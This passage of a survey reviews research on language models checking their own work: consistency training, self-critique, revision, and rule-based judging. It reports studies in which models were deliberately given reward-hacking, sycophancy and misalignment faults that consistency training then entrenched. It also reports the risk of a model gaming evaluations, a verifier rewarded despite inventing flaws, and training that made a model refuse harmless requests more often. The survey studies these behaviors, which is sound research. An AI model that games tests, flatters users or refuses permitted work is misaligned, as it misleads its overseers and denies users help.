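Choosing the better version of FLORA after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. On the instructions task, the version that asks for wrong answers lowered Gemma-2-9B's AUROC to 0.608, well below the untrained model's score. The results for that task are also the least certain, because its test had only 20 prompts.

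FLORA also differs from RankAlign in using labels and comparing answers only within a question, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the correction's effect. Removing only the correction from training lowered AUROC by 6.3 points on Python, 6.6 on instructions and 1.6 on categories. After training with FLORA, the validator's accuracy rose on Python and instructions and fell slightly on categories. For Gemma-4-31B on Python it rose from 71.4% to 88.3%, but the labels probably explain most of that, since the version of Li and colleagues' filter reached 88.2%.

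All these results concern fixed sets of candidate answers, many of them from other models. Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the trained models give better answers when they respond normally. A model draws its responses from p_G, so a better ranking by the corrected score mainly helps a system that generates several answers and chooses among them.

### The case for training on consistency

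Pres and colleagues argue for making such training a general practice. They propose a function φ that looks at two prompts and the model's responses to both, and returns 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would then maximise

ordinary objective + λ · (average value of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. To compare a generator with its validator, the first prompt asks the question and the second asks whether the model's answer is right. Other choices of φ cover sycophancy, paraphrased questions and facts that follow from each other.

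Their main argument is that a model can produce much of its own training signal, because checking whether two responses are consistent is often easier than writing the right response and often needs no answer key. They also expect consistent models to be easier to audit, because a model's account of its own behavior would be a better guide to what it does.

Training can make a model's verdicts and answers agree by changing the verdicts to fit the answers, as RankAlign mainly does, or by changing the answers to fit the verdicts, as FLORA does. Changing the verdicts makes them better reflect the answers the model tends to produce, even if those answers are wrong. Changing the answers improves them only if the verdicts were better to begin with.

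Pres and colleagues recognize that a model can satisfy φ in useless ways, such as giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They therefore want to keep the ordinary objective alongside φ, or limit how far the model moves from its starting point. They also accept that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context. In the extreme, it might give a model a stable picture of itself, which could help the model recognize and game an evaluation. But they argue that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee.

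Their position paper offers no new experiment to show that the benefits outweigh these risks. It does briefly mention a study in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

### Training that made a fault worse

That study is by Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately trained a fault into open models and then measured whether consistency training removed it. They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four faults:

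- reward hacking, where a model meets the letter of a test but not its purpose;
- emergent misalignment, where training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects;
- reliance on a misleading cue, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive;
- sycophancy, where a model confirms a user's wrong answer.

The researchers created the sycophantic models using only about 20 examples, in which a user gave the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

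The researchers then had each faulty model answer new prompts using one of five consistency methods, and trained it on the results. One method generates three responses and keeps the one the model finds most probable. Another keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in a different format. In a third, the model revises its draft, and in a fourth, it scores its own response. The fifth generates responses in three ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose among them.

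The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points.

| Fault | Models with 7–20 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −22.2 |
| Misleading cue | −0.3 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | +8.2 |

Results varied widely between runs, and the figures for the larger models come from only ten runs per fault. The direction of change in sycophancy was fairly consistent, though. Only about a quarter of runs on the smaller models reduced it, across all the methods tested. Of the five methods, revising a draft raised sycophancy the most, by 7.8 points.

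Ordinary assistant training seemed to protect against this rise in sycophancy. It rose by an average of 19.8 points across the five methods in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 0.2 in the assistant version. The danger is clearest when developers apply consistency training before training a model to be a good assistant.

Africa and Mani also tried two methods that train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading hint as it would without the hint. These cut reward hacking by about 50 points but raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points. But the trained models scored only 26% to 28% on MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, so some of these large changes may come from general damage to the models.

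Unlike RankAlign and FLORA, none of the seven methods directly trains a generator and validator to agree. The closest are the ones where a model revises or scores its own work. The study is still stronger evidence about cause than the link with clinical mistakes that Mancoridis and Hitzig found across models, because its researchers applied the training themselves and measured the fault before and after.

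### When agreement spreads an error

A filter based on agreement can raise accuracy and still strengthen an error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, 200 contain random slips and 100 repeat one misconception. The validator approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the slips and, because it shares the misconception, every answer that contains it. Of the 750 approved answers, 84% are right, up from 70%, but the share containing the misconception also rises, from 10% to about 13%.

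The model then trains on the 750 approved answers. Of these, 630 are right, so accuracy in the training data rises from 70% to 84%. But the misconception's share of the data also rises, from 10% to 13%. A developer who measured only accuracy or agreement would see an improvement.

Africa and Mani prove a general result about methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring responses are at least as likely as lower-scoring ones to contain a given fault, keeping the top one can't reduce the fault on average, and choosing from more responses either leaves its average rate unchanged or raises it. If higher-scoring responses are less likely to contain the fault, the opposite holds. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than the score of a single random response.

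Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random response is then sycophantic 50% of the time. If we sample two responses and keep the one with the higher score, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a high score, so the response we keep is sycophantic 55% of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4). With four responses, this rises to about 59%.

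This condition explains little of what happened in the experiments. The fault rate usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses. In a test on reward hacking, generating a single response worked about as well as choosing from up to 16. The researchers conclude that most of the change came from training on the model's own output, whichever response they kept.

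Sycophancy may be an exception. When the researchers trained models on a single most-likely response, with no scoring or revision, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five consistency methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. This suggests that selecting or revising responses contributed to the increase. But only one of the differences was statistically significant in paired comparisons, and most of the methods also used more random sampling than this control.

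Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one response to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Their sycophantic models gave formulaic replies full of praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. Responses from their 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models also differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, because a fault can differ between two models and still be stable within each. The increase in reward hacking at 70 billion parameters would also fit if larger models cheat more systematically, but the researchers did not establish that they do.

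Labels let training correct mistakes that the generator and validator share. FLORA has labels for some of its data, and they penalize these mistakes. On unlabeled pairs, FLORA still moves the generator towards whatever the validator prefers, right or wrong. A developer can check for this risk by measuring how often the validator approves each common type of error on a labeled sample, since a good overall AUROC can hide one type that it always approves.

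The effect of this training also depends on how the model behaves beforehand. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Africa co-authored, reports that similar methods reduced sycophancy and several other failures in ordinary assistant models. Those models mostly answered well when the prompt contained no misleading hint, so training them to respond the same way with the hint extended their good behavior to those prompts.

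## Evidence from self-critique and revision

Some experiments on self-critique run the whole loop of answer, criticism and revision, and measure whether the final answers are better than the first ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f.

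Revision raises a model's accuracy only if f/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the fraction of its wrong answers that it corrects, and h is the fraction of its right answers that it makes wrong. This means f must be greater than h for a model that starts at 50% accuracy, and more than 19 times h for one that starts at 95%.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and when it checks its own answers, it flags half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. When it revises the flagged answers, it corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils half of the right ones. Accuracy falls to 91.5%, because the model loses 4.75 points and gains only 1.25. If it flagged every wrong answer and no right ones, accuracy would rise to 97.5%.

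The imperfect check in this example has a realistic AUROC of 0.70. *one axis no brake* reports values of about 0.64 to 0.89 for how well models from six families distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. A revision does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a system can block harmful revisions only as well as it can identify right answers. When the researchers adjusted the models' activations to make revision more or less frequent, harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together.

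### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary was flawed, describe the flaw and revise the summary. When a person had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

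The researchers also compared generating, discriminating and critiquing on a common scale. For generating, they measured the quality of a typical summary. For discriminating, they had the model choose which of several sampled summaries was least likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each sample, people judged the seriousness of any valid flaw it identified, and the researchers kept the summary with the least serious flaw. Discriminating led to better choices than critiquing, so the models could detect some flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

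Only the larger models improved their summaries by revising them. Writing a critique first seemed to help only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of eight new summaries took roughly as much computation and worked about as well.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that revision without outside feedback usually made answers worse. The tests used school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA). The paper also reports accuracy when the answer key was used to stop revision as soon as an answer was right.

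| Model and task | First answer | After one revision | After two | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Some earlier studies reported gains from revision because they used the answer key to stop the model once its answer was right. This prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and it also lets the model raise its score by guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that started at 75.8% and guessed among the options it hadn't tried would reach 87.9% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than this guessing baseline.

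The wording of the request may explain some of the harm. The prompt for the mathematics problems included the words "find problems with your answer", which imply that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a net loss of one question in 200.

Huang and colleagues found that an unclear first request can make revision look useful. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first request didn't clearly say to include them all. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%. Extra computation can also make a method look better than it is. A debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% on mathematics problems using nine responses, while a majority vote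 among nine responses reached 88.2%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier objections to set a standard for reviewing research on self-correction. A fair test must not use the answer key, and the first answer must be the best the model can produce with the information available. By this standard, they found no convincing success on general tasks when a model was simply prompted to criticize itself. They also objected that in early work on critique against written principles, the first prompt had not asked for a harmless answer, so the first answer was not the best the model could produce.

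Kamoi and colleagues found in their survey that self-correction could work under three conditions. The first is that the task is unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. The second is that reliable outside feedback is available, such as the result of running a program. The third is that the model has been trained to give feedback, although many of the successful methods used more than 100,000 training examples. Models could generally revise an answer when they had reliable feedback, so the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was producing that feedback.

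### Models trained to reason at length

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to try different approaches and recognize mistakes before they answer, so much of the checking that used to require a second request happens during the first. Asking such a model to revise no longer causes the large drops in accuracy seen in 2023, but it usually improves the answer little unless the answer is easy to check.

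*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and had them revise their answers over as many as five turns. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met them all. When the models revised without feedback, their pass rates changed by between -2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%.

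The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. It mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent instead of exploring other approaches. This suggests that a model won't necessarily repeat its careful checking when asked again.

When Lee and colleagues told each model which checklist items its answer had missed, most large models passed more than 90% of the questions by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. They conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them. However, they derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the answer as well as the location of the fault. Some of the improvement may therefore come from new information.

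*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on some tasks. One is Boolean satisfiability, where the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that every part of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The paper also uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives percentages of all questions in each test.

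| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, satisfiability | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

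The small gain in the last row is the net result of many changes in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled 27% of its right answers (9.3 / 34.2) and repaired 16% of its wrong ones (10.6 / 65.8). Its score rose only because it had more wrong answers to begin with, and the gain was not statistically significant. A model that ignored its first answers and answered every question again with the same accuracy would repair and spoil equal numbers on average. On satisfiability, by contrast, almost all the changes were repairs, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers.

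Across the 23 BIG-Bench tasks, gains were generally larger on those that two other language models rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65). However, the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles, which the same models rated as relatively hard to verify and very demanding to reason through. Revision lowered accuracy on movie recommendations by 4.3 points.

Some of these gains may come from a weak first request, a problem Huang and colleagues identified. For the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, Stav and colleagues first told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then explicitly asked for reasoning in the revision request. DeepSeek V3.1's score on these questions rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, but the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons at length anyway, rose only from 80.9% to 82.3%. Stav and colleagues checked that the later requests contained no new facts about the task,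 but these requests did add advice on how to work. They also didn't compare revision with using the same computation to generate several new answers.

### Choosing among several attempts

A model can also use self-judgment to choose from several answers, without revising any of them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain tested this on 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible gain.

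If b is the accuracy of a single attempt, that figure means

(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36,

so b is about 34.7%. A perfect judge would have added 20.0 points to this, and the model's own choice added 7.2. The remaining 12.8 points correspond to 11 problems on which the model had found the right answer and then chosen a wrong one.

GPT-5.4-mini chose correctly on 36 of the 47 problems (77%) where at least one of its attempts was correct. Picking an attempt at random would have succeeded on about 63% of them. Its judgment was therefore useful, but it still passed over a correct answer on the other 11 problems.

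Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Jain finds that the stronger of the two generators left more right answers unchosen and concludes that the problem grows with ability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the number of right answers left unchosen can rise even while judgment improves. For example, a model that could gain 30 points and recovered 43% of them would fail to recover 17.1 points. That is more than GPT-5.4-mini failed to recover, even though the model recovered a larger share of its possible gain.

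Having a stronger model from another family choose the answer raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and having a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3. The test had 86 problems, so these changes amount to three problems and two. Their direction is consistent with *Mind the Gap* (2024), which found that verification by another model helps more when the verifier is stronger and less when the generator is stronger. Majority voting did not solve the problem in Jain's test, where attempts often gave many different answers.

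### Reviewing in the same session or a new one

*Cross-Context Review* tested whether a model finds more faults when it no longer sees the conversation that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways:

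- once in the original session, with the whole conversation visible;
- a second time in that session, with the first review visible as well;
- in a fresh context, with the work and the original request;
- in a fresh context, with only the work.

Each type of review ran three times, for 360 reviews in all. The study measured precision P, the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall R, the share of planted errors that the review found. It combined them into an F1 score,

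F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. The averages below leave out one run of the single same-session review.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

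In the first run, the fresh review given only the work beat all three alternatives, by 0.52 to 0.72 standard deviations of the paired differences. The paper's original version based its main claims on that run, but a revised version averages the runs and finds a clear advantage only over the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). The advantage is uncertain over a fresh review that was also given the request (p = 0.057) and not reliable over a single same-session review (p = 0.26).

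These results depend on excluding one run. In that run, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the author couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output. If the run is included, all three advantages are statistically significant.

The second same-session review is meant to rule out the possibility that any extra look would help. But the fresh review was a single review, and no condition added a fresh review after a same-session one, so the experiment doesn't show that a second look in a new session improves on the first. The second same-session review may also have scored poorly because it left out faults the first had already listed. The study did not check for this.

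Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the fresh reviews' scores, because the scoring program compared words in each review with error descriptions in Korean.

Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a fresh context when models rated their own code. They measured how lenient models were towards work they had just submitted, whereas this experiment measured how well models found deliberately planted errors. A model could be lenient about its own natural mistakes without being worse at finding planted ones.

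### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to generate better answers did not produce a matching improvement in its ability to verify them, even on the same task. Developers may therefore need to train self-assessment directly.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a model that generates mathematical proofs. The model could improve a proof using criticism from a separate verifier. But when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

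The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for serious flaws. It wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score. The verifier could therefore get full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it invented the flaws it described.

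The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified its score. Including the meta-verifier's judgment in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the figure partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

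Shao and colleagues then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment in the same format. If the response followed the format, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of analysis.

The verifier scored the proof, and the accuracy of the self-score was again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table shows the total reward when the quality of the analysis is 1.

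| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator gets the most reward for writing a good proof, but it also gets some for reporting that a bad proof is bad. Suppose a proof has probability p of being correct, and the generator must either claim that it is correct or report a serious flaw. The expected reward for self-assessment is 0.24p for the claim and 0.24(1 − p) for reporting a flaw, so reporting a flaw has the higher expected reward whenever p is below one half. A generator could therefore still approve a proof that it estimates is only 60% likely to be correct.

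After training, the generator could use its own assessments to improve its work. It made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised each attempt up to seven times. Average scores rose with more revisions, and the attempts that the generator rated highest scored well above the average. The researchers' own verifier graded these proofs, so the generator may have scored higher because it had been trained to get good grades from that verifier.

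For the contest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified real faults in its proof.

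The final generator both wrote and checked the proofs in these tests. The separate verifier contributed during training, when it supplied the rewards and the starting point for the generator. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier also replaced human labels for new proofs. Shao and colleagues do not report results for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's effect can't be separated from that of better proof-writing. The prompt may also have helped, since it included the grading rules and warned the model against claiming that a wrong solution was correct.

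### What makes a second pass informative

Revising an answer can improve it when the model uses information that it lacked or overlooked the first time. Reliable outside feedback is the most dependable source of such information. For example, a failed software test shows that something is wrong, even if the model had full confidence in its code. When an answer is easy to check, the model can get similar information without outside help, because it can test a solution without having a way to find a better one.

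Training a model to assess its own answers can make it report faults it can already detect, which would narrow the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between discriminating and critiquing. It adds no new facts about a particular answer. The training also needs a reliable standard, which in DeepSeekMath-V2 came originally from human experts.

The evidence for using a fresh context is weaker when the goal is to find more faults. A fresh context should help most with the blind spot Tsui measured, where a model fails to fix errors it knows enough to correct. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) recommends fresh contexts but warns that when a generator and evaluator share the same errors, repeated critique may increase confidence without adding information.

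Repeated approvals are stronger evidence when the checks are independent. If each of 64 independent checks had a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would get past all of them only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). But if the model has a misconception that makes every check miss the flaw, 64 approvals provide no more evidence than one.

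## Evidence from feedback based on written principles

A mathematical answer gives a checker something definite to test, but whether a response is harmful, biased or preachy depends on a standard that someone has to choose. Many developers write this standard as a list of principles and have a model judge responses against it. When the model rejects a response, the response may be bad, the model may have misjudged it, or the principle may be badly written.

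### How Constitutional AI uses a model's verdicts

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels saying which responses were harmful. Instead, they wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply it:

1. They gave a model already trained to be helpful a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
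2. They added an instruction to criticize the answer, and the model wrote a critique.
3. The model revised its answer.
4. They trained the original model on the revised answers.
5. The newly trained model wrote pairs of responses to prompts, and a model chose the better response in each pair.
6. They trained a "preference model" to predict these choices.
7. They used the preference model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

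One of the principles, which Anthropic (2023) quotes in an explainer, is to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Steps 2 and 5 of the training use a model's judgment of model output. Step 2 only helps if the model objects to an answer it has just written. If it finds nothing wrong, the revision will probably keep the harmful content, and step 4 will train a model on it. The critique also follows the answer in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own work in that format.

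In step 5, leniency matters less because the judge compares two responses from the same model. If it is equally generous to both, its choice doesn't change. The risk is that it can't recognize the harmful response or actually prefers it. Suppose the judge chooses the harmless response with probability q. A standard preference model then learns to score that response higher by

log(q / (1 − q)).

The gap is 2.2 when q is 0.9 and zero when q is 0.5, so a judge that chooses at random provides no training signal. When q is 0.3, the gap is −0.85, and training rewards the harmful response. Training can therefore entrench errors that the judge and generator share, as Africa and Mani found with sycophancy.

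Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. The model's verdicts were therefore good enough overall to train on, though this doesn't show how often they were right. Kamoi and colleagues object that the first prompt in such work doesn't ask for a harmless answer. This matters less here because Bai and colleagues wanted better training data, which they could get even if the first answer was not the model's best.

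### Judging models by their developers' own rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum standard for developers that publish rules for their models. A developer's model should follow those rules as judged by the developer's own model. The paper calls this "three-way consistency" because the rule, the response and the verdict should all agree.

The researchers used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 that Google had published for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and they kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and judge models marked whether each response followed the relevant statement.

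When the same model answered and judged under its developer's rules, 81.6% of responses passed for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models therefore rejected between 18% and 36% of their own responses. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, so there is no sign that the models were especially lenient towards themselves.

These figures don't estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant responses. They also used GPT-4.1 to test the prompts during development, which may have made the final test harder for that model than for others. The ranking of the companies is uncertain too, because each was judged against a different document, and Google's rules predate the Gemini models in the test.

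### Bad behavior, a bad judge or a bad rule

Under one of OpenAI's rules, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if followed badly, and give a disclaimer and general advice instead. When models explained how to perform CPR, which can keep a person alive after their heart stops, the judges marked the responses as violations.

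Ahmed and colleagues say that the judges followed the narrow wording of the rule and missed its purpose. But the judges had a reasonable basis for their verdict, since badly performed CPR can injure someone. The main fault is in the rule, which requires the assistant to prevent harm but discourages advice that would prevent it. A developer who used these verdicts as rewards would train the model to withhold life-saving instructions.

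Anthropic's models often failed another OpenAI rule, that refusals should usually be a single sentence and never preachy, because they refused at length and added commentary that could seem judgmental. The judges applied this rule sensibly, but Anthropic had no reason to train its models to follow another company's style preferences.

A person who reads the rejected responses can tell which explanation applies by checking whether each response breaks the rule as written and whether it is a bad response. If it doesn't break the rule, the judge made a mistake. If it breaks the rule and is bad, the model misbehaved. If it breaks the rule but is good, as in the CPR case, the developer should rewrite the rule.

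Sometimes no response can satisfy all the rules. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to look for contradictions between rules of equal authority. The model flagged 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. One rule is to leave alone anything the user didn't ask to change, while another is that code should run.

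When rules contradict each other, a judge that checks each rule separately will find a violation whatever the assistant does. But five contradictions among 405 rules probably explain few of the low scores. The researchers also rejected eight of the 13 reports, which shows that a model's complaints about rules need checking as much as its complaints about responses.

### A later test with separate judges

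In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (November 2026) reported a larger test of whether models follow written rules. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and financial regulations. They removed those that a model couldn't follow or break in a single response and those that were unsafe to test. For each one left, they wrote four prompts, ranging from a direct request to one that pressured the model to break the rule.

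Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses and was not itself tested, so the results show whether models follow their developers' rules, but not whether they approve their own work. GPT-4o broke rules that OpenAI treats as hard constraints in 58 of 160 prompts (36.2%). Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's hard constraints in none of 88 prompts, and Claude Sonnet broke them in three of 87.

Rhodes and Singer also report that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of OpenAI's hard constraints. This is higher than its 36.2% failure rate on individual prompts because a rule counts as broken if the model fails on any of its prompts. If every prompt had the same independent chance of failure, the model would break about 83% of the rules at least once in four attempts. The observed rate is lower, which suggests that its failures were concentrated on certain rules.

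OpenAI's document is also harder to follow. The two Claude models broke its hard constraints on about 19% of prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which neither company developed, scored 12.3 points lower overall on it than on Anthropic's, the same gap as GPT-4o. After adjusting for the documents' difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear evidence that any model followed its own developer's rules better than the other company's.

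GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints 41.5% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 22.0% and 23.2% for the Claude models. GPT-5.5's rate was about halfway between GPT-4o's and those of the Claude models.

To see how much the scores depended on the judge, the researchers had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 judge some of the same responses. One model's overall score varied by up to 0.216 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o's rate of breaking hard constraints varied from 22.5% to 42.5%. But the ranking of models hardly changed. Each new judge reversed only one pair of models, whose scores differed by 0.02. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges on average.

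This agreement makes the ranking more credible than any single score. It doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since all three judges could misread a rule in the same way. The researchers also dropped some qualifications when they extracted the rules, so the full document may allow some of the responses recorded as violations.

### Testing a model against its own stated rule

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own rules, then trained it to make its rules and behavior match. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored.

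The researchers could resolve such a mismatch by changing either the rule or the response. In explanation training, they sampled several versions of the rule, compared each with a typical response to a request, and rewarded the versions that fitted it. In behavior training, they held the rule fixed and rewarded the responses that followed it. A third run combined the two by minimizing

λ × (behavior loss) + (1 − λ) × (explanation loss)

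with λ = 0.5.

Deciding whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language takes judgment, so the researchers had the model itself judge each pair several times, from the standpoint of conflicting ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and used the average verdict as the reward. A vague rule should produce conflicting verdicts and receive a lower reward than a precise one.

For an outside test, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the model's rules to write some requests that the model should refuse if the rules were accurate, and others that it should answer. The table shows how often the model refused the first kind, how often it complied with harmful requests from the safety test HarmBench, and how often it refused harmless requests from real conversations.

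| Training | Refused when its rule said it would | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15.0% | 1% |
| Explanation | 92% | Smaller reduction than in the other runs | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The rise from 36% to 92% and the fall from 15.0% to 0.5% came from separate runs, so no single model achieved both. Behavior training also made the model ten times as likely to refuse a harmless request.

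Another test shows the limits of using the model as its own jury. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing its rules. The researchers measured the benefit of the rules as

(accuracy with rules − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the rules raised accuracy from 60% to 92%, the score would be 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. Explanation training raised the score from −0.09 to 0.81. After behavior training, the score was −0.29, so Gemini's predictions were less accurate with the rules than without them. Behavior training had made the responses fit Llama's interpretation of the rules, but the rules were still vague enough for Gemini to interpret them differently.

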